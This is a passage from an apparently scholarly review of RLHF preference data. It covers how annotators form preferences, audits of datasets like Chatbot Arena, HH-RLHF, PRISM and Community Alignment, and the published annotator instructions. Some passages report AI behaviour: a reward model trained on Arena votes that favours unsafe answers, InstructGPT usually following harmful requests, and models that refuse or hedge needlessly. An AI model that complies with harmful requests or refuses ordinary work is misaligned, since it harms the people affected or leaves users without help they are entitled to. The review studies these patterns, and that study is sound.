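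Purely random labels make a constitution less accurate, but they don't favour any feature in the long run, so they are unlikely to produce a rule that holds up on new pairs. Labels are a more serious problem when annotators without an opinion fall back on a habit. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking and found that annotators tended to skip the later part of responses. Someone who reads only the openings might regularly pick the response that begins with a direct answer. The resulting principle, "choose the response that gets to the point", would sound like a considered view about good writing.

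### Preferences formed during the task

Psychologists have raised the deeper doubt that people may form many of their preferences only when asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments on two conditions that a fixed preference should meet. It should not change with the description of the options (description invariance) or with the method used to elicit it (procedure invariance).

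In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets. The first gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the second, including 87% of those who had chosen the first.

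Economists suspected that the experiments were flawed. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible objections, designed a study to address them, and still found the reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Another experiment that Slovic describes is closer to preference labelling. People chose between two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% picked that one. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programs equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the program that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that choosing encourages people to go by the attribute they consider most important, which is easier than weighing amounts and easier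 to justify. Filling in a number forces them to make the trade-off.

Preference labels record choices, so principles distilled from them may exaggerate whatever annotators consider most important. If annotators care most about accuracy, their labels could make them seem willing to give up a lot of clarity for a little more accuracy, when a different task would have shown them weighing the two more evenly.

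### Four kinds of response

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to the labels used to train language models. It divides annotators' responses into four kinds and proposes ways to recognise each.

| Kind | What lies behind the response | Proposed test | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Repeat the item later and see whether the answer changes, especially where nothing gives a reason for it to | Exclude it or give it less weight |
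| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Change the wording but not the meaning, and see whether the answer changes | Improve the way of asking; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, or a different understanding of the criterion | Look for illogical answers on clear cases; compare how groups respond to the same items | Fix the task or screen annotators |
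| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a firm one | See whether answers hold steady across such changes | Use it for training |

In their notation, r(x, c) is an annotator's response to item x under conditions c, which include the time, the wording, the order of presentation and the instructions. The underlying preference may be for one response, for the other, or absent. A single response can't show which, because a person with no preference still has to pick something, and the conditions can distort a preference that does exist. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose collecting responses to the same items under different conditions. For items repeated over time, they calculate:

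consistency = number of items with the same response both times / number of items repeated

An annotator who flips a coin between two responses should make the same choice on about half of repeated pairs. A short test can't reliably identify such people, because with 20 repeated pairs, a coin-flipper would match on 13 or more about 13% of the time. Researchers can make the same calculation for reworded items and for pairs shown in reverse order. A low score on reversed pairs suggests that the annotator is settling for the first acceptable response. Researchers can also check whether an annotator takes similar positions on different items that concern the same value, such as several pairs that set honesty against tact.

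These checks can count instruction-following as a genuine preference, which matters for distilled principles. Suppose an annotator is following a guideline to prefer shorter answers. She will make the same choice next week, with the responses in reverse order, and when the question is worded slightly differently, so she passes every check. Ghafouri and colleagues include instructions among the conditions c, but none of their consistency measures changes what the instructions ask for.

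### Consistent answers to a different question

Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators interpret a word, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each can apply their own reading every time and score highly on every repeat. But their disagreements are partly about what the word means, and a researcher could mistake them for a conflict of values. In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, a question about helpfulness would be said to lack measurement invariance here, because it doesn't measure the same thing in different groups.

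Finding such differences takes other methods. Researchers can compare people from two groups who answer most items alike and look for items on which the groups still diverge, a pattern called differential item functioning. They can also compare how items correlate with each other in each group, or ask annotators how they understood the criterion.

An annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" could accurately report which response contains more information while personally caring more about kindness. A principle drawn from her labels would then reflect how she understood the task, and a developer would learn little from it about the assistant she would want. Ghafouri and colleagues may therefore be too generous in saying that such an annotator is still expressing a genuine preference, about a quality the developer did not intend.

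Clearer instructions are the natural remedy, but they also add to g. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many annotation protocols underspecify the criteria, especially for expert annotators, and leave a reward model to learn them from the choices. For developers who want to change how annotators judge citations, it suggests clear rubrics and tools that make the cited material easier to understand. A rubric should make annotators' readings more alike, but the more precisely it defines a good citation, the less can be learned from the labels about what the annotators would have looked for without it. Ghafouri and colleagues also doubt that definitions fully solve the problem, since definitions contain abstract terms of their own.

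### How much instability matters

A standard defence of inconsistent labels is that they can come from a stable preference. In a random-utility model such as Bradley-Terry, each option has a fixed value to a person, but each choice includes a random error. Suppose an annotator's score for A is 0.85 higher than her score for B. She will pick A 70% of the time, and two of her labels on the same pair will match only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A consistency test would score her close to someone who picks at random, but she has a preference that enough labels would reveal. Achen similarly objected to Converse that a person with a stable opinion can give unreliable answers.

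Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models, with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could in principle fit any pattern of inconsistency. But they object that such models blur the distinction between labels that contain no information about values and labels that are informative under only one wording. They think a developer should discard the first kind, and ask again more carefully for the second. They also argue that errors need not cancel out, since the less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave lower harm ratings on average.

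For distilled principles, the defence is sound if annotators' errors are unrelated to the features the principles describe. Close calls then reduce accuracy without creating a false rule. But if the errors tend to favour longer responses, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the sum of v and the effect of those errors.

Constructed preferences can also carry information, though Ghafouri and colleagues rate their signal as weak. They draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people hold many considerations and answer from whichever ones are salient at the time. On that account, even a choice made on the spot reflects something the person cares about. The people who picked the safety program that saved more lives presumably did care about lives, though the experiment casts doubt on how much money they would have given up for each one. A distilled principle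 may likewise name something that matters to annotators but give it the wrong weight, which is a particular concern when a constitution ranks its principles or keeps only the top five.

Some of the researchers Slovic cites think surveys on complex questions should help people construct their preferences deliberately. They compare the designers of such surveys to architects, who help build a defensible view, rather than archaeologists, who uncover one that already exists. The calibration weeks at the start of a data contract also help annotators form consistent judgments, but the developer decides in advance what a good judgment looks like.

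### What the annotators are there to do

Whether the developer's influence is a fault depends on the annotators' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment, answering as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, in which case the developer has reason to follow their choices even when it disagrees with them.

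InstructGPT is one of Coyne's examples of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. An annotator in this role does the job properly by following the guideline. A weight of 0.2 + 1.0 would be a success, and a principle that repeats the guideline would show that annotators had followed it. A large v would be desirable only where the annotators' own preferences happened to match the designers'.

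Coyne classifies HH-RLHF as evidence because Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. If labels are supposed to show what a community thinks, v is the quantity of interest and g interferes with measuring it. By contrast, a pharmacist's label on a dosage question is evidence about facts. It is useful because she knows the right dose, and a principle such as "choose the response with the correct dose" doesn't need to express anything personal about her.

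If annotators have authority, v matters again, and the developer has less freedom to clean the data. Coyne advises against validating such labels by how well annotators agree with one another or with the designers' answers. The same reasoning seems to count against excluding people whose answers vary over time, which Ghafouri and colleagues' scheme might recommend, since voters without a settled opinion still get a vote. But Coyne's case for authority depends on a random or representative selection of annotators, which few datasets have.

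Coyne mentions ICAI as a method that makes these distinctions prominent. For example, a constitution extracted from InstructGPT's labels would mainly be a check on whether contractors had understood what OpenAI wanted. Presenting it as a statement of what people value would be what Coyne calls misattribution, in which the public account of a process doesn't match how it worked. Coyne warns that this can make responsibility for a model's harms appear to shift from the developer to the annotators.

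Annotators often don't know whose standards they are supposed to apply. OpenAI's instructions told them to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that an annotator reading this might apply company policy, her own standards or those of her community. If annotators choose different standards, a principle distilled from their pooled labels may reflect a compromise that none of them believes in.

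Coyne advises choosing annotators' role separately for each quality they judge. Designers can reasonably set a chatbot's tone themselves, but should consult community standards about what is offensive and seek binding public input on whether the chatbot should take a stance on political controversies. Principles within one constitution may therefore need different tests. A principle about tone could come entirely from the guidelines without misleading anyone, but one about offensiveness needs evidence that it reflects people's own views.

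### Tests for a principle

If a principle states a value the annotators hold, its weight should stay stable when conditions change. Comparing weights estimated over many pairs is a better test of this than counting how often annotators repeat individual labels, because an annotator may change her mind on a third of the close pairs and still give accuracy the same importance every week.

Time is the simplest condition to vary. Researchers can estimate the weight again after some weeks and compare the start of a work session with the end. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes annotators' stable characteristics from changes that annotation conditions cause within one rater. A preference for short answers that appears only in the last hour of a shift probably reflects tiredness more than a liking for brevity.

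A principle that reflects a value should also have a similar weight when the question is reworded. Researchers could ask some annotators which response is better and others which they would rather receive. If a principle has a large weight under one question and almost none under the other, it may depend on how people understood the question. This test won't detect annotators who interpret every version in the same unintended way, so researchers also need interviews or comparisons between groups.

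Researchers can test the effect of instructions by randomly giving some annotators guidelines that omit the relevant sentence or give the opposite advice. Giving the opposite advice is the harder test because it shows whether annotators keep a preference when told to abandon it. A developer that wants annotators to apply its judgment can accept a principle that fails these tests, since it wanted the instructions to determine their choices.

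The last condition is the style of the responses. Researchers can change a superficial feature while keeping the substance the same, then see whether annotators' choices follow the feature or the substance. In the renewable-energy example, the response that mentions public health is seven words longer than the other. Padding the other response with repetition would make it the longer one without adding information. Annotators who wanted the extra information should still choose the response that mentions health, while those who used length as a shortcut should switch to the padded one.

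## What audits of published datasets found

Researchers who audit a published dataset look for features that the chosen responses share. Because the labels are already finished, they can't test the effect of changing the guidelines or padding a response. But they can study far more choices than most experiments could collect, and they can compare datasets that different people labelled in different ways. If a rule holds in one dataset and reverses in another, the differences between the datasets may suggest where the rule came from.

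### From pairs of responses to features

Movva and colleagues carried out the most detailed of these audits. Their method, WIMHF (short for *What's In My Human Feedback?*), was designed so that they would not have to guess in advance which features matter. They ran it on seven datasets, including Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and a collection of Reddit comments. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness might dominate annotators' choices there and the method would probably not detect it.

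In the first step, Movva and colleagues convert each response into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers, and subtract one response's list from the other's. The result contains information about how the two responses differ, but not in a readable form. To extract readable features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a limited set of features, most of which must be zero for any given input. They allow 32 features per dataset and about four per pair. To reconstruct thousands of differences from so few features, the network has to learn contrasts that recur, such as emojis in one response and none in the other. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of it and negative if the second does. This step doesn't use the labels, so the features describe only the differences annotators could choose between.

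The second step describes the features in words. A language model reads five pairs on which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Five examples can mislead, so another model reads 300 different pairs and decides which response in each fits the description better, or that neither does. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these verdicts and the feature's actual values. The researchers keep the best of five descriptions and drop the feature if the best one has no statistically significant correlation. Average fidelity was only 0.33, so a description gives only a rough idea of its feature. Movva and colleagues advise starting with the descriptions and then reading the pairs.

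Only the third step uses the labels. For each feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

Pr(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The coefficient β estimates how much the feature matters when two responses are equally long. Movva and colleagues also express it as a change in win rate, the percentage points the feature adds to a response's predicted chance of being chosen.

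They tested how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture by comparing predictions from all the features combined against those of a reward model fine-tuned on the same labels. They measured AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly picked win above a randomly picked loss, so guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The gap was small on Arena (0.700 and 0.716) but large on HH-RLHF (0.587 and 0.789), so a list of rules for HH-RLHF omits most of what a reward model can learn from it. Some of the missing information probably concerns how well a response suits its prompt, because the features describe only the response.

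Movva and colleagues also compared the ten strongest rules from WIMHF with ten from ICAI on each of five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of the 50 WIMHF rules significantly predicted the labels, against 28 of the 50 from ICAI. ICAI's rules tended to be general, such as answering the question directly and with specifics, and they missed Arena voters' preference for headings and bold type. The WIMHF features also seem fairly stable. On HH-RLHF, changing the random seed or the embedding model produced closely matching features, whereas ICAI's lists can change a good deal depending on which model writes them. But the autoencoder doesn't use the labels, so this stability reflects the responses and is not evidence that annotators' preferences are stable. Movva and colleagues also state that they can't be sure the features caused anyone's choice.

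### One instruction, two sets of rules

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a conversation guided by their values, but the rules WIMHF found in the two datasets have little in common.

In PRISM, 21 models answered independently, and their responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. An informative answer gained 44 points over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. Declining to express an opinion on a controversial topic lost 14 points, and asserting a definite opinion lost 8. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses together and was instructed to make their values diverse. These responses varied in content but hardly in style, so the rules concern content. For example, offering practical steps rather than advice about mindset gained 17 points, and suggesting destinations off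 the beaten path lost 7.

The emphasis on balance in PRISM's list and on practicality in Community Alignment's may reflect the responses participants could choose from rather than what they value. Community Alignment's participants saw few refusals they could vote against, and PRISM's had few chances to choose between a luxury holiday and a cheap one. Zhang and colleagues found that drawing on several models is not enough to fill such gaps. They recommend negatively correlated sampling, in which including one response makes similar ones less likely to be included, and compare it to rules for electing a committee that represents a range of voters.

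However, sampling for variety can introduce its own artifacts into the labels. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, one of the largest effects in the dataset. A principle distilled from this effect would read "choose the response that does not emphasise sustainability", which would look like a political value.

Movva and colleagues doubt that annotators rejected responses about sustainability because they oppose it. They note that 75% of the annotators identify as centre or left-leaning, and they also looked at the response pairs. In one, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event. The chosen response suggests a classic black tuxedo, while the rejected one says sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices and recommends renting or buying second-hand. In another, a beginner asks for help building a website,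 and the rejected response starts with the environmental impact of having one. Movva and colleagues conclude that annotators rejected these responses because sustainability had little to do with the request.

The examples are better evidence than the political figure, since people in the centre or on the left may not want environmental advice from a chatbot. The rest of the list also supports the explanation. The strongest positive feature, at 36 points, was giving concrete suggestions without turning the question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique. Responses lost 25 points for offering cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details. They gained 20 points for not emphasising community, 19 for not emphasising technology and 14 for avoiding an economic angle. Few ideologies oppose all of these, so a simpler explanation is that annotators disliked answers bent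 towards a theme they hadn't asked about. The themes probably came from the sampling instruction, which required the model to express four sets of values even in an answer about websites.

Irrelevance may not explain everything. The size of the sustainability effect varied with annotators' politics and country. The theme of traditional, cautious choices that respect authority gained 17 points. In another published example, the user asks what is driving the growth of remote work. The rejected answer, about lower carbon emissions, is at least on topic, so annotators may have found it less convincing than the chosen answer about well-being.

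If Movva and colleagues are broadly right, the annotators valued answers that addressed the question, and the principle misnames that value because of the pairs they saw. On prompts where the environment matters, such as a question about insulating a house, annotators who wanted relevance should stop penalising sustainability, but a reward model that had learned to avoid the topic might keep penalising it.

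### Refusals and jokes

The largest effect in Arena was a 31-point loss for responses that refused the user's request. HH-RLHF showed the opposite preference, with a 14-point loss for responses that went along with a violent or illegal request. At first sight, the two groups of annotators seem to disagree about safety.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences with a different method. A language model marked which response in each pair showed more of each trait on a fixed list of 40. These marks were then compared with annotators' choices using Cohen's kappa (κ), a measure of agreement beyond chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the share of matching choices is (1 + κ)/2. For the trait "refuses to answer the question", this means annotators picked the response marked as refusing more about one time in eight in Arena (κ = −0.75), one time in three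 in PRISM (κ = −0.33), and three times in five in MultiPref (κ = 0.18).

Differences in how the labels were collected could produce much of this contrast on their own. An Arena voter wrote the prompt and presumably wanted what it asked for, which a refusal doesn't provide. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers were told to pick the more harmful response, so the apparent preference for deflecting unethical requests partly reflects which responses they recognised as harmful. The same person could vote for a lurid story on Arena and mark a similar one as harmful in HH-RLHF without any change in values.

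Movva and colleagues describe the Arena votes against refusals as potentially unsafe. Many of their examples involve explicit sexual content, but others are less clear. In one, a user asks for an interview with the sole survivor of a plane crash and hints broadly that she ate the others. One model wrote it, and the other declined because of the implied harmful acts. A voter who picked the interview may just have wanted a black comedy. Responses that avoided sexual content did 14 points worse, and this effect stayed the same when the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, so annoyance at refusals isn't the whole explanation.

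Preferences about tone also reverse between datasets. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred in Arena and on Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a clear advantage in Arena, but in PRISM it was the largest disadvantage of all the features they compared. *Feedback Forensics* found the same reversal for casual language, with a kappa of 0.20 in Arena and −0.30 in PRISM.

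Some of these comparisons use the term "preference label" loosely. In the Reddit data, people wrote the responses, and the "annotators" are everyone who upvoted them. A comment counts as preferred if it has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the comment it is paired with. The datasets also differ in topic, since PRISM's participants were encouraged to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion.

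A change of sign between datasets therefore doesn't prove that a principle is an artifact. People who want the tone to suit the occasion would enjoy a joke about whether a hot dog is a sandwich and dislike one about abortion. Their labels would yield "prefer informal responses" from one dataset and "prefer formal responses" from the other. Both rules would come from the same value, but neither would include the condition under which it applies. A developer who pools the datasets, as is common, trains on labels that imply contradictory rules.

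### Reversing a thousand labels

Movva and colleagues also tested what a model learns from the votes against refusals. They took the Arena pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of them, and fine-tuned a small reward model on the resulting data. On the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where random guessing would score 25%, the model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%. The model trained with 1,000 pairs swapped scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other areas such as maths and instruction following.

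The original model's score of 8.9% is much worse than guessing, so it had learned to favour the unsafe answer. The researchers changed the labels and kept the rest of the training the same, so the result is good evidence that those labels caused the behaviour. It also shows that an audit can be useful in practice, because developers can use the feature to find particular pairs to inspect and change.

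The experiment does not show why people voted as they did. One voter might enjoy toxic content, another might be testing what the models would write, and a third might be tired of needless refusals. All three would produce the same label, and reversing it would have the same effect on the reward model whatever the motive. A developer may well decide that a model should refuse such requests regardless of what voters want, but the corrected dataset then reflects the developer's judgement.

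The votes also determine Arena's rankings. When Movva and colleagues recomputed the ratings with the 1,000 labels reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 112-point gain raises a model's chance of beating an equally rated opponent from 50% to 66%.

### Rules that are common and rules that are strong

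The refusal rule seldom applies, but it predicts the label well when it does. A rule about length applies to almost every pair but is a weak predictor. Findeis and colleagues measured how often a rule applies separately from how well it predicts the label in their bias study using ICAI. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand those that looked like undesirable biases, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. In the table, relevance (Rel.) is the percentage of pairs to which the rule applied, as classified by a language model, and accuracy (Acc.) is the percentage of those pairs on which the rule matched the label.

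| Rule favouring the response that... | Acc., AlpacaEval | Acc., Arena | Acc., PRISM | Rel., AlpacaEval | Rel., Arena | Rel., PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is too long | 52 | 57 | 58 | 80 | 97 | 97 |
| repeats itself | 45 | 40 | 35 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| uses a numbered list | 73 | 62 | 72 | 12 | 46 | 18 |
| takes a firm stance without nuance | 59 | 57 | 49 | 11 | 11 | 31 |
| puts neutrality ahead of information | 50 | 41 | 58 | 2 | 10 | 46 |

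The AlpacaEval figures for redundancy and neutrality rest on fewer than 50 pairs each and mean little.

Numbered lists predict choices more accurately than length does in all three datasets, but the list rule applies to fewer pairs. In every 100 Arena pairs, the list rule is right about 28 times and wrong about 17 times, a net gain of 11. The length rule is right about 55 times and wrong about 42 times, a net gain of 14. In PRISM, where lists are rarer, the net gain is 8 for lists and 15 for length. In these two datasets, ICAI's usual ranking by net gain would put length first, while a ranking by accuracy would put lists first. Neither ranking shows which the annotators cared about more, because how often the list rule applies depends partly on how often the models wrote lists.

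The datasets also differ on neutrality. PRISM's participants chose the more neutral response 58% of the time, and Arena's voters did so 41% of the time. A related rule, which favors definitive stances, fits the labels well in AlpacaEval and Arena. Findeis and colleagues suggest that annotators may have been reacting against models that hedge too much. If so, the same people might prefer nuance once models stopped hedging, and the rule would describe a fault of the models available at the time. The researchers found no direct evidence of gender or minority bias in their constitutions, but they warn that such biases may affect too few pairs to produce a high-ranking principle.

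*Feedback Forensics* combines the two properties in one number:

strength = κ × relevance

For refusals in Arena, this gives −0.75 × 0.07, or about −0.05, and for verbosity, 0.16 × 0.96, or about 0.15. By this measure, verbosity matters about three times as much as refusal, although a refusal nearly always loses and a wordier answer wins only 58% of the time.

Both measures also depend on how well a model can detect a trait. *Feedback Forensics* checked this on 100 Arena pairs, which one of its researchers labelled for ten traits without seeing the model's verdicts. When the researcher and the model both considered a trait relevant, they agreed 90% of the time on which response was more verbose, but only 61% of the time on which was more factually correct. These errors usually make a trait look less important than it is. An annotator who cared most about accuracy could therefore appear to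 care mainly about length and layout, which are easy to measure. WIMHF can also miss a concern for accuracy, because it leaves out questions with objectively correct answers.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an older audit, measured correctness more directly. It sampled about 5,200 Arena pairs and had GPT-4-Turbo rate each response on most of 29 properties, including the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. A regression then estimated how often a response would win if it were better on one property and equal on the rest. A response with fewer severe errors had a 63% chance of winning with human voters and a 76% chance when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Having fewer minor errors made no difference with human voters, who would choose such a response 49% of the time.

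Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced models are. Voters may have cared less about errors or failed to notice them, and only the first would reflect their values. The comparison also favours GPT-4-Turbo, because that model had identified the errors. Their other findings resemble those of later audits. Voters disliked responses that admitted limits and favoured responses that supported opinions expressed in the prompt. On unsafe prompts, harmlessness was among the three least preferred properties.

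In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) classified the values that appear in RLHF datasets. Information seeking and wisdom or knowledge were the most common, while prosocial and pro-democratic values were underrepresented. Such counts are useful for finding gaps in a dataset, but they are weak evidence of annotators' preferences. If most prompts are requests for information, information seeking will be common whichever responses the annotators choose.

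### What controlling for length removes

Annotators are known to favour longer answers, so Movva and colleagues control for length in all their regressions to find what else matters. They call this control optional. Without it, features that resemble length appear among the expressed preferences.

Controlling for length can remove an artifact or a value, depending on why the longer answers won. Suppose responses with a worked example win 60% of the time overall, but only 52% of the time against responses of equal length. If voters were skimming and picking the longer text, 52% is the better estimate of how much they care about examples. But if they read carefully and like examples, the control removes part of the value the audit was meant to find. An example takes up space, so a response that includes one and is no longer than its rival has probably left something else out. The 52% then measures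 how often voters prefer an example to whatever it replaced.

Several results suggest that annotators don't choose longer responses purely by reflex. In the ICAI table, the rule for overly lengthy responses matches most labels, but the rule for redundant information matches only 40% in Arena and 35% in PRISM, so annotators tend to reject responses whose extra words visibly repeat what has already been said. The preference for length also varies by task. In Arena, the *Feedback Forensics* strength of verbosity is 0.20 for songwriting and 0.16 for résumés and cover letters, but −0.03 for professional emails, where conciseness has a strength of 0.10. If voters always used length as a shortcut, they would favor longer emails too. They seem to have some idea of how long each kind of text should be.

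Other results fit the shortcut explanation better. In MultiPref, verbosity had a strength of about 0.31 among annotators with relevant expertise, 0.37 among ordinary crowdworkers and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers suggest that non-experts and models may rely more on simple heuristics. But experts could also want less explanation because they already know the subject, in which case the difference would reflect a real preference.

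The control for word count is incomplete because it assumes that each extra word changes the log-odds by the same amount. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, a brief reply without explanation still lost 28 points after the adjustment. Some of that loss may be a nonlinear effect of length, and some may be because annotators wanted an explanation.

Auditors could avoid part of the problem by reporting every effect both with and without the length control. A rule whose effect hardly changes is not a by-product of length, but one whose effect shrinks a lot, like the rule about worked examples, remains ambiguous. In *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) proposes a new kind of dataset, whose annotators would declare their own constitutions for comparison with the extracted ones. Few annotators would declare that longer is better. If the extracted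 list contained that rule and the declared constitutions included thoroughness instead, researchers would still need to find out whether the annotators had looked for thorough answers or settled for long ones.

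## What annotators were told

Developers have published some of the instructions given to annotators for the best-known datasets, and these range from ranked criteria to a request for the annotator's own opinion. An auditor who finds that annotators favour thorough answers can use these instructions to check whether the developer asked for thoroughness.

### From ranked criteria to personal opinion

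NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference leave the least room for personal taste. Annotators compare two responses on instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in descending order of importance. They should search the internet when unsure of a fact, and prefer a response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. They may call a response "slightly better" only if the two are equally correct and follow the prompt equally well. They can't declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look harder at small differences. Before choosing, they also score each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so the developer's categories are already in mind when they choose.

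OpenAI gave its InstructGPT annotators definitions of "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples of each. The printed instructions include a rule for conflicts between the three, but also a request that annotators use their best judgment. In borderline cases, annotators were told to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

The instructions excerpted in Ouyang and colleagues' paper are a poor guide to the labels that trained the model, because they come from the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions throughout the project. Annotators had to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first in the final evaluations. A constitution distilled from the training labels might therefore rank helpfulness above harmlessness, and one distilled from the evaluation labels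 might reverse the order, even if the annotators cared about the same things throughout. A reader who compared the first constitution with the printed instructions would wrongly conclude that the annotators had ignored them.

Anthropic left more to its crowdworkers. For the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, they chose the "more helpful and honest" response and mostly decided for themselves what that meant. The interface did display basic instructions and link to a longer page with examples. Bai and colleagues also messaged about 30 regular workers on Slack every day, discussed difficult cases with them, and at one point sent them more advanced instructions. An outsider can't tell how far those conversations narrowed the meaning of "helpful".

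PRISM participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a response good. But they had just completed a survey on how important they found qualities such as factuality and fluency, which may have brought those qualities to mind.

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to follow their own opinion, not an external rubric. But annotators first went through a training phase and later faced attention tests and human audits of their written explanations. Annotators who have to explain their choices to an auditor may lean towards the response that is easier to defend.

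In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) asked annotators to choose whatever they "personally find more useful", but also told them to watch for problems such as unfinished words or a response that turns into an invented dialogue between a person and an AI. He based these instructions partly on OpenAI's. If such borrowing is common, two datasets could yield similar principles because their guidelines share a source. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems that the principles reflect annotators' values.

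Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from a data vendor, combines the two approaches more openly. The project's stated aim is to learn which responses people prefer and why, but annotators must rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", and explain their ranking in the same terms. The template is only an example of such guidelines, not evidence of what the annotators of any particular dataset received. But a constitution distilled from labels collected this way could easily consist of those three criteria.

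### Labels beside the instructions

The table lists some known patterns next to the published instructions. For InstructGPT, the patterns are in the finished model's behaviour, which reflects the labels only indirectly. The HelpSteer2 correlations concern the helpfulness scores, but these scores closely track the preference labels. The entries for PRISM and Community Alignment, and the one about jokes, come from the audits by Movva, Findeis and their colleagues.

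| Dataset | Pattern | Published instructions |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | The model hedges on simple questions | Asked for, according to the researchers |
| InstructGPT | The model usually follows harmful requests | Fits the training instructions; against the printed ones |
| HelpSteer2 | Correct responses score as more helpful (correlation 0.94) | Asked for |
| HelpSteer2 | Length hardly affects the helpfulness score (correlation 0.08) | Fits the penalty for needless length |
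| HelpSteer2 | The second response wins more often than the first | Against the text, if order is the cause |
| HH-RLHF | Responses with dead links often win | Against the text |
| HH-RLHF | Flippant jokes lose | Left open |
| PRISM | Informative answers beat refusals | Left open |
| PRISM | Longer answers win somewhat more often | Left open |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps beat advice about mindset | Left open |
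| Community Alignment | Answers that emphasise sustainability lose | Left open |

The preference for dead links is the clearest case of labels that go against the instructions. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only helpful and honest responses, but the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. The researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking, but they point out that a broken link is among the easiest lies to catch. The most likely explanation is that people wanted sources but didn't click on the links. A principle such as "choose the response that links to sources" would then describe something the annotators cared about, even though many of the labels behind it were mistakes by their own standards.

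In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The criteria give no weight to order, so a habit of favouring the response read last would be an artifact. But Wang and colleagues can't rule out that stronger models happened to write more of the second responses.

How a preference for hedging is classified depends on which instructions a reader has seen. Ouyang and colleagues partly blame their model's hedging on an instruction to reward epistemic humility, but that instruction doesn't appear in the printed excerpt. The excerpt does include an example in which a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the right response corrects the false premise instead of answering "It's not totally clear". Someone who has read only the excerpt might decide that annotators who rewarded hedging had gone against their instructions. The researchers,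 who knew the rest of the instructions, think those annotators were following them.

When instructions leave a matter open, they are unlikely to have caused the pattern in the labels, but any other artifact could have. Length in PRISM is an example. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* instructed models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not distort the ratings. The rule favouring overly long answers still matched PRISM's labels about as often as those in Chatbot Arena, where answers can be much longer. Most people can read 50 words in about 15 seconds, so skimming is a less convincing explanation than it would be for two pages of text. Perhaps participants wanted the extra content, or took length as a sign of effort.

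Community Alignment told annotators to follow their own opinions. Almost nothing can conflict with that instruction, so the lack of conflict isn't evidence in favour of its principles. Even the penalty for sustainability, which probably arose because the theme was forced into unrelated answers, is compatible with the instruction.

### Obedience and agreement

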